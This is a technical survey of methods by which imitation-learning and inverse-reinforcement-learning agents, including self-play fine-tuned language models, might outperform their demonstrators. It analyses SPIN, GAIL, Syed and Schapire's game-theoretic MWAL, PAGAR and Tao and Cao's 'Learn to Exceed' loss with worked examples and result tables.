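Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) applies a margin to language models. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model already trained on prompts x and human answers y. The model writes its own answer y′ to each prompt. They then train a scoring function f to give a large average margin f(x, y) − f(x, y′). This objective treats the human answer as better on every prompt.

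They write f in terms of the model itself, as λ log[p_new(y|x)/p_old(y|x)], where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives to an answer before and after the update. The new model is thus both the judge in this round and the source of answers in the next. The loss to minimise is

E[ℓ(λ log(p_new(y|x)/p_old(y|x)) − λ log(p_new(y′|x)/p_old(y′|x)))]

with ℓ(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which falls as the margin grows.

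Training can stop only when the model answers with the same probabilities as the human data. If the old model already does so, y and y′ come from the same distribution and the average margin is zero for any f. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss is then at least ℓ(0), which the model achieves by staying as it is. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any other model, a change would reduce the loss at some value of λ.

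The ideal update makes the consequence for a superior learner easy to see:

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) × (p_data(y|x)/p_old(y|x))^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of human answers. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, the humans are right 70% of the time, and the model is right 90% of the time. With λ = 2, one update lowers the model's accuracy to 82% and the next lowers it to 77%. An actual model would follow this path only loosely, but the objective pulls a model that is better than its data back towards the data.

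In the experiments, the model started out worse than the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 50,000 prompts, and its average score on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point together. Chen and colleagues write that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model, but the answers in their dataset came from OpenAI's models, so the demonstrator was another language model. The gains are measured against the starting model, so they don't show how the learner compared with the demonstrator.

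### Demonstrations alone, since 2025

In later work, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a critic on written chains of reasoning. They argue that if every expert example counts as good and every learner example as bad, the critic can learn to recognise the expert's style instead of sound reasoning. They therefore count a learner's reasoning as good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's. They also corrupt some expert examples and count those as bad, so that the critic can't judge by style alone.

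This drops the assumption that the demonstrator's reasoning is always better than the learner's, but it keeps the demonstrator's answers as the standard. If a learner corrected an expert's wrong answer, the method would still class the correction as bad. Fanconi and colleagues compare their method with supervised fine-tuning, the language-model version of behavioural cloning, across three models and three benchmarks. Their method won in 7 of the 9 combinations, though this count favours it by using the best of three versions for each combination. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, one model scored 85.8% with the learned reward and 70.1% with fine-tuning, but only 38.4% with the version whose critic judged every word fragment separately. Fine-tuning also learns from the demonstrator, so beating it does not show that the learner surpassed the demonstrator.

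In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) show the critic an expert answer and a learner answer side by side. The critic earns a reward for picking out the expert's answer, and the learner earns one when the critic picks the learner's by mistake. If the learner's answer is recognisably better than the expert's, the critic can therefore tell them apart and earn its reward by choosing the worse one. Cai and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the critic declare a tie for a partial reward. If a tie earns a reward of 0.6, for example, a critic that maximises its reward names an expert only when it is more than 60% sure, so a slight improvement goes unpenalised. They introduced ties because the critic can only guess when the learner is as good as the expert, and random guesses made training unstable.

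The method beat the alternatives that learn without an answer checker by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 on general mathematics. In poetry, where GPT-5 judged the learner's poems against the expert's, its win rate was 19.1 points above the baselines. The learner would surpass the expert only if its poems won more often than they lost, and a lead over other learners doesn't show that.

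Chip design allows a direct comparison of learner and demonstrator. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 50 expert-assisted layouts for each of two chips and trained policies to place the large components. One of their two learners solved a max-min objective like the one above, in a form that computes reward and policy from a single function. On one chip, its layout had less horizontal wiring congestion than the expert's (0.17% against 0.28%) but was worse on the other five measures, including total wire length (121.5 metres against 108.5). On the other chip, it tied with the expert on one measure and was worse on four. The lower congestion makes the first layout better overall only if the designers care mostly about horizontal congestion.

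### When learners finish ahead anyway

Ho and Ermon did measure learners that scored higher on average than their demonstrators, which were policies they had trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. These are the average scores, with standard deviations across runs, on their five simulated walking and running tasks with the largest set of demonstrations. Feature matching here means a version of Abbeel and Ng's approach that also uses neural-network policies.

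| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL learner | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 ± 106 | 4,840 ± 95 | 502 ± 376 |
| Hopper | 3,571 ± 184 | 3,561 ± 3 | 3,331 ± 4 |
| Walker | 6,717 ± 846 | 6,832 ± 255 | 4,368 ± 267 |
| Ant | 4,228 ± 424 | 4,133 ± 879 | −5,122 ± 703 |
| Humanoid | 9,575 ± 1,751 | 10,362 ± 61 | 5,193 ± 25 |

Counting the smaller sets, the GAIL learner's average was higher than the demonstrator's in 12 of 19 comparisons. If the demonstrator's averages rest on 50 runs, as the learner's do, the learner's lead in the table is about 19 standard errors on HalfCheetah, 3 on Humanoid and 1 on Walker. Ho and Ermon repeated training from different random starts only on their simpler tasks, so these figures don't show how often another training run would give the same result. But the HalfCheetah lead is too large to be luck in the test runs. Tao and Cao, who propose a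 loss meant to help the learner surpass the demonstrator, also report a conventional max-margin baseline that beat its demonstrator.

An exact copy of the demonstrator would get the same average score, so the learners that scored clearly higher had not copied their demonstrators exactly. Ho and Ermon did not test why.

One explanation is that the learner averages out the demonstrator's noise. Suppose a demonstrator picks the right action 60% of the time. A learner that always takes the demonstrator's most common action makes no mistakes, while one that matches the occupancy measure makes as many as the demonstrator. The explanation therefore requires something that keeps the learner from matching exactly, such as a network that cannot reproduce the noise. The smaller spread on Humanoid and Walker is consistent with a learner that has fewer bad runs. Fewer bad runs would not explain HalfCheetah,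 where the spread hardly changed and the average rose by more than three of the demonstrator's standard deviations. Less randomness in the actions could have improved every HalfCheetah run, but nobody measured that.

Averaging can also do harm. Swamy describes a simulated drone whose expert avoided trees in different ways. A learner that matched the mean of the expert's actions flew straight into the first tree.

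Early stopping works on the delivery robot, where the learner has the skilled policy after one round. If it stops any earlier, the robot just stands still, so someone has to know when to stop. Abbeel and Ng inspected their driving policies, and Ren and colleagues' algorithms return the policy that does best on validation data. If that validation uses the true reward, this selection uses information that the demonstrations lack. Ho and Ermon trained for a fixed number of rounds, 500 for most of these tasks and 1,500 for Humanoid, which may have left the gap open. None of these studies reports tracking the gap and the true score together as training continues, which would test whether the lead shrinks as the gap closes.

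GAIL's reward may also have helped in a way that has little to do with the demonstrator. Since −log D is always positive, every additional step adds reward. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid a fall ends the run, so the reward encourages the learner to stay upright even where the demonstrator would have fallen. This too is conjecture, and it cannot apply to HalfCheetah, where every run has the same length.

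The remaining possibility is that the reward class is too coarse to penalise the improvement. Suppose the delivery robot's owner also cares about battery use, which the learner does not measure. The reward step then scores every policy with 0.5 speed points and 0.5 care points the same, whether it saves the battery or drains it. The learner can match the demonstrator on speed and care and still be better for the owner, but the objective does not steer it towards such policies. Ho and Ermon's results suggest that this freedom helps little by itself. Feature matching used a much coarser class of rewards than GAIL, and it was not clearly ahead of the demonstrator on any task at any dataset size. On Ant it did far worse than choosing actions at random, which scores about −70. To help the learner reliably, the class has to leave out the rewards that would punish an improvement and keep those that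 would punish a decline, as Syed and Schapire tried to do by excluding negative weights.

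## Can limiting the possible rewards let the learner do better?

Syed and Schapire describe learning from a demonstrator as a game. The learner chooses a policy, or a mixture of policies, with feature expectations μ. An opponent then chooses the reward weights that make the learner look worst next to the demonstrator. The weights have to be non-negative and add up to 1. The game value is the lead that the learner can guarantee:

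v\* = max over policies, min over w: (w·μ − w·μ_E)

Without negative weights, the designer must define every feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal. To avoid collisions, for example, the designer would use a feature that is high while the car touches nothing.

Since the weights add up to 1, the expression in brackets is a weighted average of the learner's leads on each feature. The opponent minimizes this average by putting all the weight on the feature where the lead is smallest, so the learner tries to make its smallest lead as large as possible.

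On the delivery robot, the skilled policy leads the demonstrator by 0.2 on speed and 0.1 on care, which guarantees 0.1. Mixing in some of the cautious policy does better. If the robot follows the skilled policy with probability p and the cautious one otherwise, its leads are

speed: 0.5p − 0.3

care: 0.3 − 0.2p

Raising p increases the lead on speed and reduces the lead on care, so the smaller lead is largest when the two are equal, at p = 6/7. The mixture then scores (0.629, 0.629), and v\* = 9/70, or about 0.129. Standing still scores zero on both features, so the learner never uses it.

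This mixture is worth 0.629 to the owner, between the demonstrator's 0.50 and the skilled policy's 0.65. The learner gives up 0.021 because it doesn't know the owner's weights. An owner who valued only care would gain just 0.1 from the skilled policy.

### When the game value is above zero

The game's value, v\*, is never negative. This would be immediate if the learner could copy the demonstrator exactly, but Syed and Schapire let the learner mix only deterministic policies, and the demonstrator may act at random. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of such a game is the same whichever side moves first. If the opponent commits to its weights first, the reward is fixed, and every Markov decision process with a fixed reward has an optimal deterministic policy. The learner can pick that policy and score at least as much as the demonstrator, whatever weights the opponent chose.

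By the same reasoning, if v\* is zero, the opponent has some weights under which no policy beats the demonstrator, so the demonstrator is optimal under an allowed reward. If no such weights exist, v\* is positive and the learner can guarantee a gain. A demonstrator who is not optimal under any allowed reward is a problem for a margin method but an advantage for the learner in this game. In the delivery robot example, Abbeel and Ng's reward step kept the demonstrator ahead by penalising speed, which the opponent here can't do.

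v\* is positive only if some mixture beats the demonstrator on every feature. If the demonstrator is unbeatable on even one, v\* is zero, however badly the demonstrator does on the others. Suppose the robot's demonstrator follows the cautious policy. No available policy earns more than its 0.8 care points, so if the learner departed from it, the opponent could put all the weight on care and make the learner score below the demonstrator. The learner would therefore copy the cautious policy, worth 0.50 to the owner, and ignore the skilled one.

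### How the algorithm reweights the features

A game with many policies is too large to solve directly. Syed and Schapire adapt a method that Freund and Schapire developed for repeated games, and call the result MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. It starts with equal weights on all k features and runs for T rounds:

1. The policy step finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for the current weights.
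2. The learner estimates that policy's feature expectations μ.
3. The reward step multiplies the weight on each feature i by β raised to the power Gᵢ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Here Gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4 is the learner's lead on feature i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The base β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)) is less than 1, so a large lead shrinks a feature's weight more than a small one does. The reward therefore shifts towards the features on which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator. At the end, the learner returns a mixture that gives each round's policy the same probability.

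On the delivery robot, the skilled policy scores higher under equal weights. Its lead on speed is 0.1 larger than its lead on care, so the weight moves gradually towards care. Once care has more than 5/7 of the weight, the cautious policy scores higher. The cautious policy's lead on care is 0.6 larger than its lead on speed, so one cautious round moves the weights back about as far as six skilled rounds had moved them. In the long run the learner picks the skilled policy six times for every time it picks the cautious one, which gives the 6/7 and 1/7 above.

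The guarantee for the finished mixture is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v\* − ε

In each round, the learner picks the best policy for the current weights, so its lead under those weights is at least v\*. The reweighting rule ensures that, averaged over many rounds, the opponent does almost as well as if it had used the best fixed weights from the start. So the mixture's lead under any fixed weights, including the true ones, cannot be much below v\*.

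Unlike Abbeel and Ng's bound, this one doesn't limit how much better the learner can do than the demonstrator. At least one of the individual policies in the mixture also meets the guarantee, but which one depends on the true weights.

The required number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of k, so going from 2 features to 64 multiplies it by six. For the 64-feature grid and the tolerance used earlier, the formula gives about 14,000 demonstrations instead of roughly 100,000. Syed and Schapire believe that the saving in demonstrations also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

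All of this assumes that the learner knows how its actions change the world. Syed and Schapire sketch a version for a learner that doesn't. This learner estimates the effects of the actions the demonstrator took often and treats every other action as leading to a dead end. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with the cube of the number of states, and the learner has little chance of finding improvements in places the demonstrator rarely visited.

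### The gain comes from knowing the signs

Suppose the designer isn't sure whether speed and care are good or bad. The designer can add minus speed and minus care as features, so that non-negative weights can express a preference in either direction. But a learner that leads the demonstrator by 0.129 on speed then trails by 0.129 on minus speed, and the opponent can put all the weight on minus speed. The learner's only safe choice is to go back to matching the demonstrator on both original features, so v\* falls to zero.

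If the designer doubts only the sign of care and adds minus care as a feature, v\* is again zero, because the learner can't beat the demonstrator on both care and its negative. The learner could still match the demonstrator's 0.5 care points and raise speed to 0.583 by following the skilled policy five times in six and standing still otherwise, but that gain isn't guaranteed. Syed and Schapire nevertheless recommend including both versions of a feature when its sign is uncertain.

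The demonstrations may contribute very little. Syed and Schapire show that the algorithm also runs without a demonstrator if μ_E is set to zero, and then finds the policy with the best worst-case score. The delivery robot would still choose the 6/7 mixture, because its demonstrator scores 0.5 on both features, and subtracting the same number from each does not change which mixture is best. If the demonstrator scored 0.3 on speed and 0.6 on care, the learner would follow the skilled policy only 3/7 of the time, because it would have a higher care score to beat.

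### Learning from a bad driver

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a simulator where a car drives through random traffic on a three-lane highway. They used three features. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three available speeds. One demonstrator drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. The other, the "bad" one, drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. For comparison, Syed and Schapire ran the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

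| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's learner | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's learner | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's learner | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's learner, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

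Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced both demonstrators. Syed and Schapire's learner beat the bad driver on all three features, but its recorded results were the same with no demonstrator. The improvement came from the features, which already encoded that crashing and leaving the road are bad.

With the fast driver, the learner did better than the guarantee. That driver already had the highest possible speed and never left the road, so v\* was zero, yet the learner cut collisions by more than half. In the game, any policy that keeps the speed, stays on the road and crashes no more often than the demonstrator is equally good. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, links such gains to lexicographic optimality, which usually means making the smallest lead as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. He proves that multiplicative weights find such solutions under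 certain technical assumptions about the game. Multiplying a weight by a positive number never brings it to zero, which probably helps because the learner always has some reason to avoid a crash.

The experiment is a small demonstration in a toy simulator, and the figures come without any measure of spread across runs.

### Wrong signs, missing features and units

Assuming the wrong sign for a reward weight can turn the learner's gain over the demonstrator into a loss. If the bad driver's employer had wanted collisions, say for a stunt film, the learner's perfect record would have been a complete failure. In the delivery example, the mixture leads by 0.129 on both features, so its true lead is 0.129 times the sum of the true weights. For an owner with weights of (−0.7, 0.3), who strongly prefers slow deliveries, that lead is −0.051, which means the demonstrator was better.

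A missing feature can cause the same problem. Suppose the owner also cares about battery life, on which the demonstrator scores 0.6, the skilled policy 0.1 and the cautious one 0.5. With equal weights on all three features, the demonstrator's value is 0.533 and the learner's mixture's is 0.471. The demonstrator was conserving the battery, but the learner could not take this into account because battery life was not among its features.

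Syed and Schapire's theorem includes a term for such errors. Let ε_R be the largest difference in any state between the true reward and the closest reward that the allowed weights can express. The tolerance ε must then include 2ε_R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 per step lowers the guarantee by 0.2, which is more than the delivery robot's gain.

The designer's choice of units matters less, because rescaling a feature by a positive number never changes whether v\* is positive. Rescaling can still change the policy, although Syed describes the algorithm as particularly insensitive to units. For this robot, if each care point counted double, the skilled policy would lead by 0.2 on both features, and the learner would always use it.

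### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

Even with the right features and signs, the learner may misjudge its own policies if the demonstrator acts on information missing from the recordings. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem with a causal version of the game. They subtract the learner's score from the demonstrator's, so a negative game value means the learner outscores the demonstrator.

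In one example, a learner watches drone footage of cars on a highway. In the simple case, a driver following another car has two choices, one with a distance score of 1 and the other with a score of 0. Operating errors lead the driver to make the worse choice 10% of the time. The learner knows only that the reward rises with the distance score, so it always makes the better choice and scores 1, while the driver averages 0.9.

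Now suppose that the right choice depends on whether the car in front is slowing down, and that the driver can see its tail light but the drone can't. The driver always chooses correctly and scores 1, so in the footage both choices are always followed by a score of 1. The learner therefore infers that any policy will do as well as the driver. But if it makes the same choice every time, it is right only half the time and scores 0.5, so it is no longer even guaranteed to do as well as the driver.

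Bareinboim and colleagues' remedy requires the designer to supply a causal diagram showing how variables, including unrecorded ones, affect one another. The learner then plays the game using only policies whose results it can work out from the recordings. If some policies qualify, and both the diagram and the set of allowed rewards are correct, this restores Syed and Schapire's guarantee that the learner does no worse than the demonstrator and surpasses it when the game value is negative.

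In a small simulation, Bareinboim and colleagues gave their learner the hint that the reward rises with two of five signals. The learner consistently scored higher than the demonstrator, while ordinary behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning did not. But the true reward they state is the exclusive-or of the five signals, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Raising one signal can lower that reward as easily as raise it, so it is hard to tell how the hint produced the gain.

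### One policy for many candidate rewards

Syed and Schapire's designer narrows the rewards by declaring signs. Another way is to let the demonstrations do the narrowing, without insisting that the demonstrator is optimal. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, keep every reward under which the demonstrator comes within a chosen distance of the best policy. PAGAR stands for "protagonist antagonist guided adversarial reward". For each candidate reward r, the learner's regret is the gap between its score and the best possible score:

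Regret(π, r) = max over π′ of J(π′, r) − J(π, r)

The learner, or protagonist, looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all the candidate rewards. A second policy, the antagonist, trains on the current reward to estimate the best possible score. Syed and Schapire compare the learner with the demonstrator under each reward, while Zhou and Li compare it with the best policy.

The delivery robot shows why a set of rewards can be better than a single one. Suppose a method considers non-negative weights that add up to 1 and picks the reward under which the demonstrator is closest to optimal. It would return (2/7, 5/7), where the demonstrator is 0.129 short. But the skilled and cautious policies score the same under those weights, so a learner trained on that reward alone might choose the cautious one and gain nothing for the owner. If we instead keep every reward under which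 the demonstrator is at most 0.15 short, the weight on speed can be anything from 0.25 to 0.5. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret is then again the mixture of 6/7 skilled and 1/7 cautious, which is never more than 0.021 below the best under any of these rewards.

That calculation assumes, as Syed and Schapire do, that the signs of the reward weights are known. PAGAR does not require this. Zhou and Li acknowledge that no policy can do well under both a reward and its negative, and they rely on the demonstrations to rule out enough of the bad candidate rewards.

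In the PAGAR paper's worked example, a robot has to visit each of two places with a probability of at least 0.5. To succeed, it must choose one of its two opening actions between 50% and about 70% of the time. The single reward that best fits the demonstrations values only one of the places, and a learner trained on it chooses that action every time and fails. With a wide enough set of candidate rewards, PAGAR's policy visits both places often enough.

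*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Zhou and Li, defines a task by the policies that count as acceptable. A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. Zhou and Li prove that PAGAR finds an acceptable policy if the candidate set includes aligned rewards, those rewards separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones clearly enough, and some policy has low regret under all the candidates. They expect the demonstrator's own policy to have this low regret. The theorem guarantees that the learner is acceptable, but not that it outperforms the demonstrator.

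Their experiments also compare PAGAR with other learners, not the demonstrator. On small maze tasks, it learned from 10 demonstrations, or from one, with less practice than the adversarial methods it built on. It also did better when moved to mazes with a different layout. On four simulated robots trained from recorded data, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the average score on three and left the fourth unchanged. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah, from 80.8 to 92.9 over four training runs.

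### Learning which answers are acceptable

A version of the same problem arises with language models, because a question can have a huge number of correct answers and the training data usually contain only one or a few. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the true reward belongs to a known, finite set of reward functions, each scoring every possible answer. They found while writing the paper that Syed and Schapire's method, adapted to single-step decisions, gives a similar algorithm.

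They argue that the usual training method, which makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, can fail in this setting. Suppose every question can be answered "yes" or "no". A strict marking scheme accepts only "no", and a lenient one accepts both. If the strict scheme is correct, the demonstrator always answers "no", but the lenient scheme fits the data just as well. A model that fits the demonstrations perfectly may therefore answer "yes" to every new question and always be wrong.

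Joshi and colleagues instead give each candidate scheme a weight, starting at 1, and the learner chooses the answer whose accepting schemes have the greatest total weight. In the example, both schemes accept "no" and only one accepts "yes", so the learner answers "no". After each answer, the learner receives a correct demonstration but no feedback on its own answer. It sets the weight of any scheme that rejects the demonstration to zero, and doubles the weight of any that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer.

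With correct demonstrations, this learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of candidate schemes. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true scheme, so after M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ. The total weight never exceeds N, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, and so the doubling adds no more weight than the learner removes. Therefore 2ᴹ can't exceed N. With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, however many correct answers each question has.

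When the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, another version of the method adjusts the weights instead of setting them to zero. The guarantee is that the learner's expected reward will be at most ε below the demonstrator's. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε if the demonstrator is optimal and 1/ε² in general. The bound has no term like v\*, so Joshi and colleagues guarantee only that the learner will match the demonstrator to within ε, though the bound doesn't rule out the learner doing better.

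The result is theoretical, and the simple version of the algorithm is impractical for a real language model because it has to store a weight for every candidate reward function. If the candidates are all the settings of a network with a million 32-bit parameters, there are up to 2 to the power of 32 million of them.

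## What does the loss designed to exceed the demonstrator do?

In *Learn to Exceed*, Tao and Cao (2020) wanted a learner that surpasses its demonstrator without a designer having to declare which features are good. They object to maximum margin methods mainly because these look for a reward under which the demonstrator always beats the learner. They add that good demonstrators are hard to find, and that most methods have to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. They know of only one earlier method that aims to beat the demonstrator, Syed and Schapire's, and they consider its linear reward impractical.

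The replacement consists of a neural network that assigns a reward to each state, a new way of adding those rewards up, and a loss built around a "unidirectional minimum margin". The margin term in this loss is the ordinary maximum margin objective written with the opposite sign, not its reverse as the name suggests. Only a second, smaller term favours the learner.

### Averaging over discount factors

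A learner usually doesn't know how heavily its demonstrator discounts the future, and a wrong guess can make a sensible demonstration look foolish. Tao and Cao therefore choose a set Γ of possible discount factors and define the "stereo utility" of a trajectory τ as

U(τ) = average over γ in Γ of G(τ, γ)

where G(τ, γ) is the discounted total of the inferred rewards along τ. In most of their experiments Γ contains 0.9 and 0.995.

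Suppose a robot can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after twenty steps. The later reward is worth 0.24 now if γ is 0.9, and 1.81 if γ is 0.995. A learner that used γ = 0.9 would count a demonstrator's choice to wait as a mistake. The average of the two discounted values is 1.03, so the two choices are about equally good under the stereo utility.

This limits the effect of misjudging the demonstrator's patience. It doesn't change whether the loss favours the learner or the demonstrator, because the same average applies to both sets of trajectories.

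### The sign of the margin

The objective that Tao and Cao start from is

minimise over rewards: U(learner) − U(demonstrator)

The reward step reduces the difference between the learner's score and the demonstrator's (learner minus demonstrator) by finding a reward under which the learner scores less and the demonstrator scores more, as in Abbeel and Ng. This step changes only how their behaviour is scored, and the difference can fall below zero, so minimising it is not the same as closing the gap between them.

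In *Learn to Outperform Demonstrators via Reward and Policy Co-learning*, a later version of the work, Wu, Tao and Cao (2024) acknowledge that the formula is equivalent to maximising the demonstrator's lead. They write that the philosophy differs because the aim is to "push the learning agent to catch up with the demonstrator", but the policy step of any maximum margin method already does that.

Tao and Cao were concerned that this difference might diverge during training, so they added a second term. The full loss is

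L = −(1 − ρ) E[G(learner)] + ρ [U(learner) − U(demonstrator)]

where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. The added term is lower when the learner's own inferred score is higher, so it favours rewards under which the learner does well. The policy step affects only this term, which makes it ordinary reinforcement learning on the inferred reward.

The policy step and the reward step therefore work against each other in the margin term, but both raise the learner's score in the added term. The policy step does this by changing the learner's behaviour, which can also raise the true reward. The reward step does it by assigning a higher value to whatever the learner already does, which leaves the true reward unchanged.

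### How training runs

In each episode, the learner runs its policy once and uses the reward network to score the states it visits. It then updates the policy with an actor-critic method. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect, and the update makes actions that led to more reward than expected more likely.

The reward changes much less often. Tao and Cao reason that a novice needs more guidance than an expert, so they update the reward when the episode count reaches the next number in the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). The gaps between updates grow by about 60% each time. At each update, the learner freezes its current policy, runs it once, obtains a demonstration, and adjusts the reward network's parameters to lower the loss. It does this K times before returning to policy training. The weight ρ then shrinks by 1%.

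This schedule avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every reward, and it can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed when K is small. With K = 1, a run of 5,000 episodes contains 20 reward updates and needs 20 demonstrations. For its hardest simulated task, *Learn to Exceed* uses K = 200 and at most 2,000 episodes, which allows 18 rounds of 200 updates. That requires up to 3,600 demonstrations, more than the number of episodes in which the learner practises.

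### What the reward step does to a linear reward

Tao and Cao do not analyse how their loss changes the reward, so the calculations here and in the next two parts are independent of their paper. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, G and U use the same discounting, and the learner's policy is the same in both terms. With μ_L for the learner's feature expectations and μ_E for the demonstrator's, the loss becomes

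L = w·[(2ρ − 1)μ_L − ρμ_E]

and the reward step moves the weights in the direction

ρμ_E − (2ρ − 1)μ_L

On the delivery robot, the demonstrator earns (0.5, 0.5) in speed and care points. Suppose the learner has already found the skilled policy, which earns (0.7, 0.6). At ρ = 0.99, the direction is (−0.191, −0.093). Both weights fall, even though the owner values both features and the learner has the best policy available. If the weights started at zero, the next policy step would make the robot stand still. At ρ = 0.3, the direction is (0.43, 0.39), so both weights rise and the learner keeps the skilled policy.

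When ρ is above 1/2, the reward step penalises what the learner does, as a margin method would. At ρ = 1/2 the formula no longer depends on the learner's features, and below 1/2 the reward step favours what the learner does.

A reward step that raises the reward for the learner's behaviour does so even when that behaviour is bad. Suppose the earlier robot can be in a corridor or at a parcel desk, and the demonstrator is always at the desk while the untrained learner is always in the corridor. At ρ = 0.3, the step adds 0.4 to the corridor's reward for every 0.3 it adds to the desk's. If the two rewards started equal, the learner would stay in the corridor. Whenever ρ is below 1/3, the step gives more weight to the learner's behaviour than to the demonstrations.

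### Which side of one half?

Tao and Cao first write the loss with a single weight λ on the margin, where λ = ρ/(1 − ρ), and require λ to be less than 1, so ρ must be less than 1/2. A few lines later they allow any ρ below 1, and in every experiment they start with ρ = 0.99, which makes λ equal to 99.

In the published pseudocode, ρ shrinks too slowly to reach the permitted range in a 5,000-episode run. The line that shrinks it is part of the reward update, so ρ falls by 1% per update, not per episode. At the twentieth and last update of the run, ρ is still 0.82 and λ is about 4.5. The first update with ρ below 1/2 would be the 69th, which the Fibonacci schedule places at about 73 trillion episodes. If ρ shrank after every episode instead, it would fall below 1/2 after 68 episodes. But if the experiments followed the pseudocode, every reward update in them was mainly a maximum margin update.

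The added term still makes some difference. For ρ above 1/2, the linear loss can be rewritten as

L = −(2ρ − 1) w·(κμ_E − μ_L), with κ = ρ/(2ρ − 1)

This is an ordinary margin objective for an imaginary demonstrator whose feature totals are all κ times the real one's. At ρ = 0.99, κ starts at 1.01 and ends at 1.29 on the twentieth update, so the learner's target moves from 1% to 29% beyond the demonstrator's total on every feature.

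When more of every feature is better, aiming for this target should help the learner surpass the demonstrator. But if a feature counts collisions, the target also has up to 29% more collisions. Syed and Schapire's method requires the designer to specify each feature's sign. This loss benefits from the same assumption, though here the assumption is implicit.

The delivery robot has only good features, so the added term should help it. Suppose its weights start at zero, it begins by standing still, and it switches to the best available policy after each reward update. Over 20 updates with the shrinking ρ, it chooses the skilled policy 16 times, the cautious one 3 times and standing still once. With a pure margin objective, which lacks the added term, the counts are 14, 3 and 3. The average value to the owner is 0.595 with the term and 0.53 without it.

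Both versions happen to end on the skilled policy, which is worth 0.65. But Tao and Cao keep the final policy instead of a mixture, so the result depends heavily on when training stops. If it stopped after the seventh update, the robot would stand still. The last inferred reward is also far from the owner's, with about 30 times as much weight on speed as on care.

### A loss with no lower bound

The added term does not prevent the divergence that worried Tao and Cao. Both terms are proportional to the reward, so multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the loss by ten. If any reward makes the loss negative, scaling that reward up makes the loss as low as we like.

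There is almost always a reward that makes the loss negative. If the reward is linear, weights equal to ρμ_E − (2ρ − 1)μ_L do so unless that vector is zero. When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, the margin term is zero, but the loss is still −(1 − ρ)G, which falls without limit as the learner's inferred rewards grow.

Ng and Russell capped the reward, Abbeel and Ng limited the length of the weight vector, and Syed and Schapire required the weights to add up to 1. Tao and Cao describe no comparable limit. In a short run the reward may not have time to grow large, since it changes only about 20 times. Growth in the reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it makes each actor-critic update bigger, which could make the policy's training unstable. Capping the reward or penalizing its size would remove the problem.

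### Results in simulation

Tao and Cao tested the method on standard simulated control tasks. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright; they raised the step limit from the usual 200 to 1,000. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It comes in two versions, with either three possible actions or a continuously variable push. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot with four joints is scored on how far it walks without falling and how little motor effort it uses.

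The CartPole demonstrator was a type of controller that engineers normally derive from a simplified linear model of the pole. Its variable force was reduced to a push left or right. The other demonstrators were policies trained on the true reward. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 1,000 random starting states, except on BipedalWalker, where the figures for the demonstrator and the new learner cover 500 runs.

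| Task | New learner | Demonstrator | Learner trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, steps balanced (more is better) | 1,000 ± 0 | 716 ± 310 | 972 ± 148 |
| MountainCar, steps to the top (fewer is better) | 135 ± 22 | 253 ± 143 | 135 ± 32 |
| MountainCar with continuous push, steps to the top | 273 ± 61 | 417 ± 127 | 393 ± 120 |
| BipedalWalker, score | 298 ± 27 | 288 ± 69 | 290 ± 25 |

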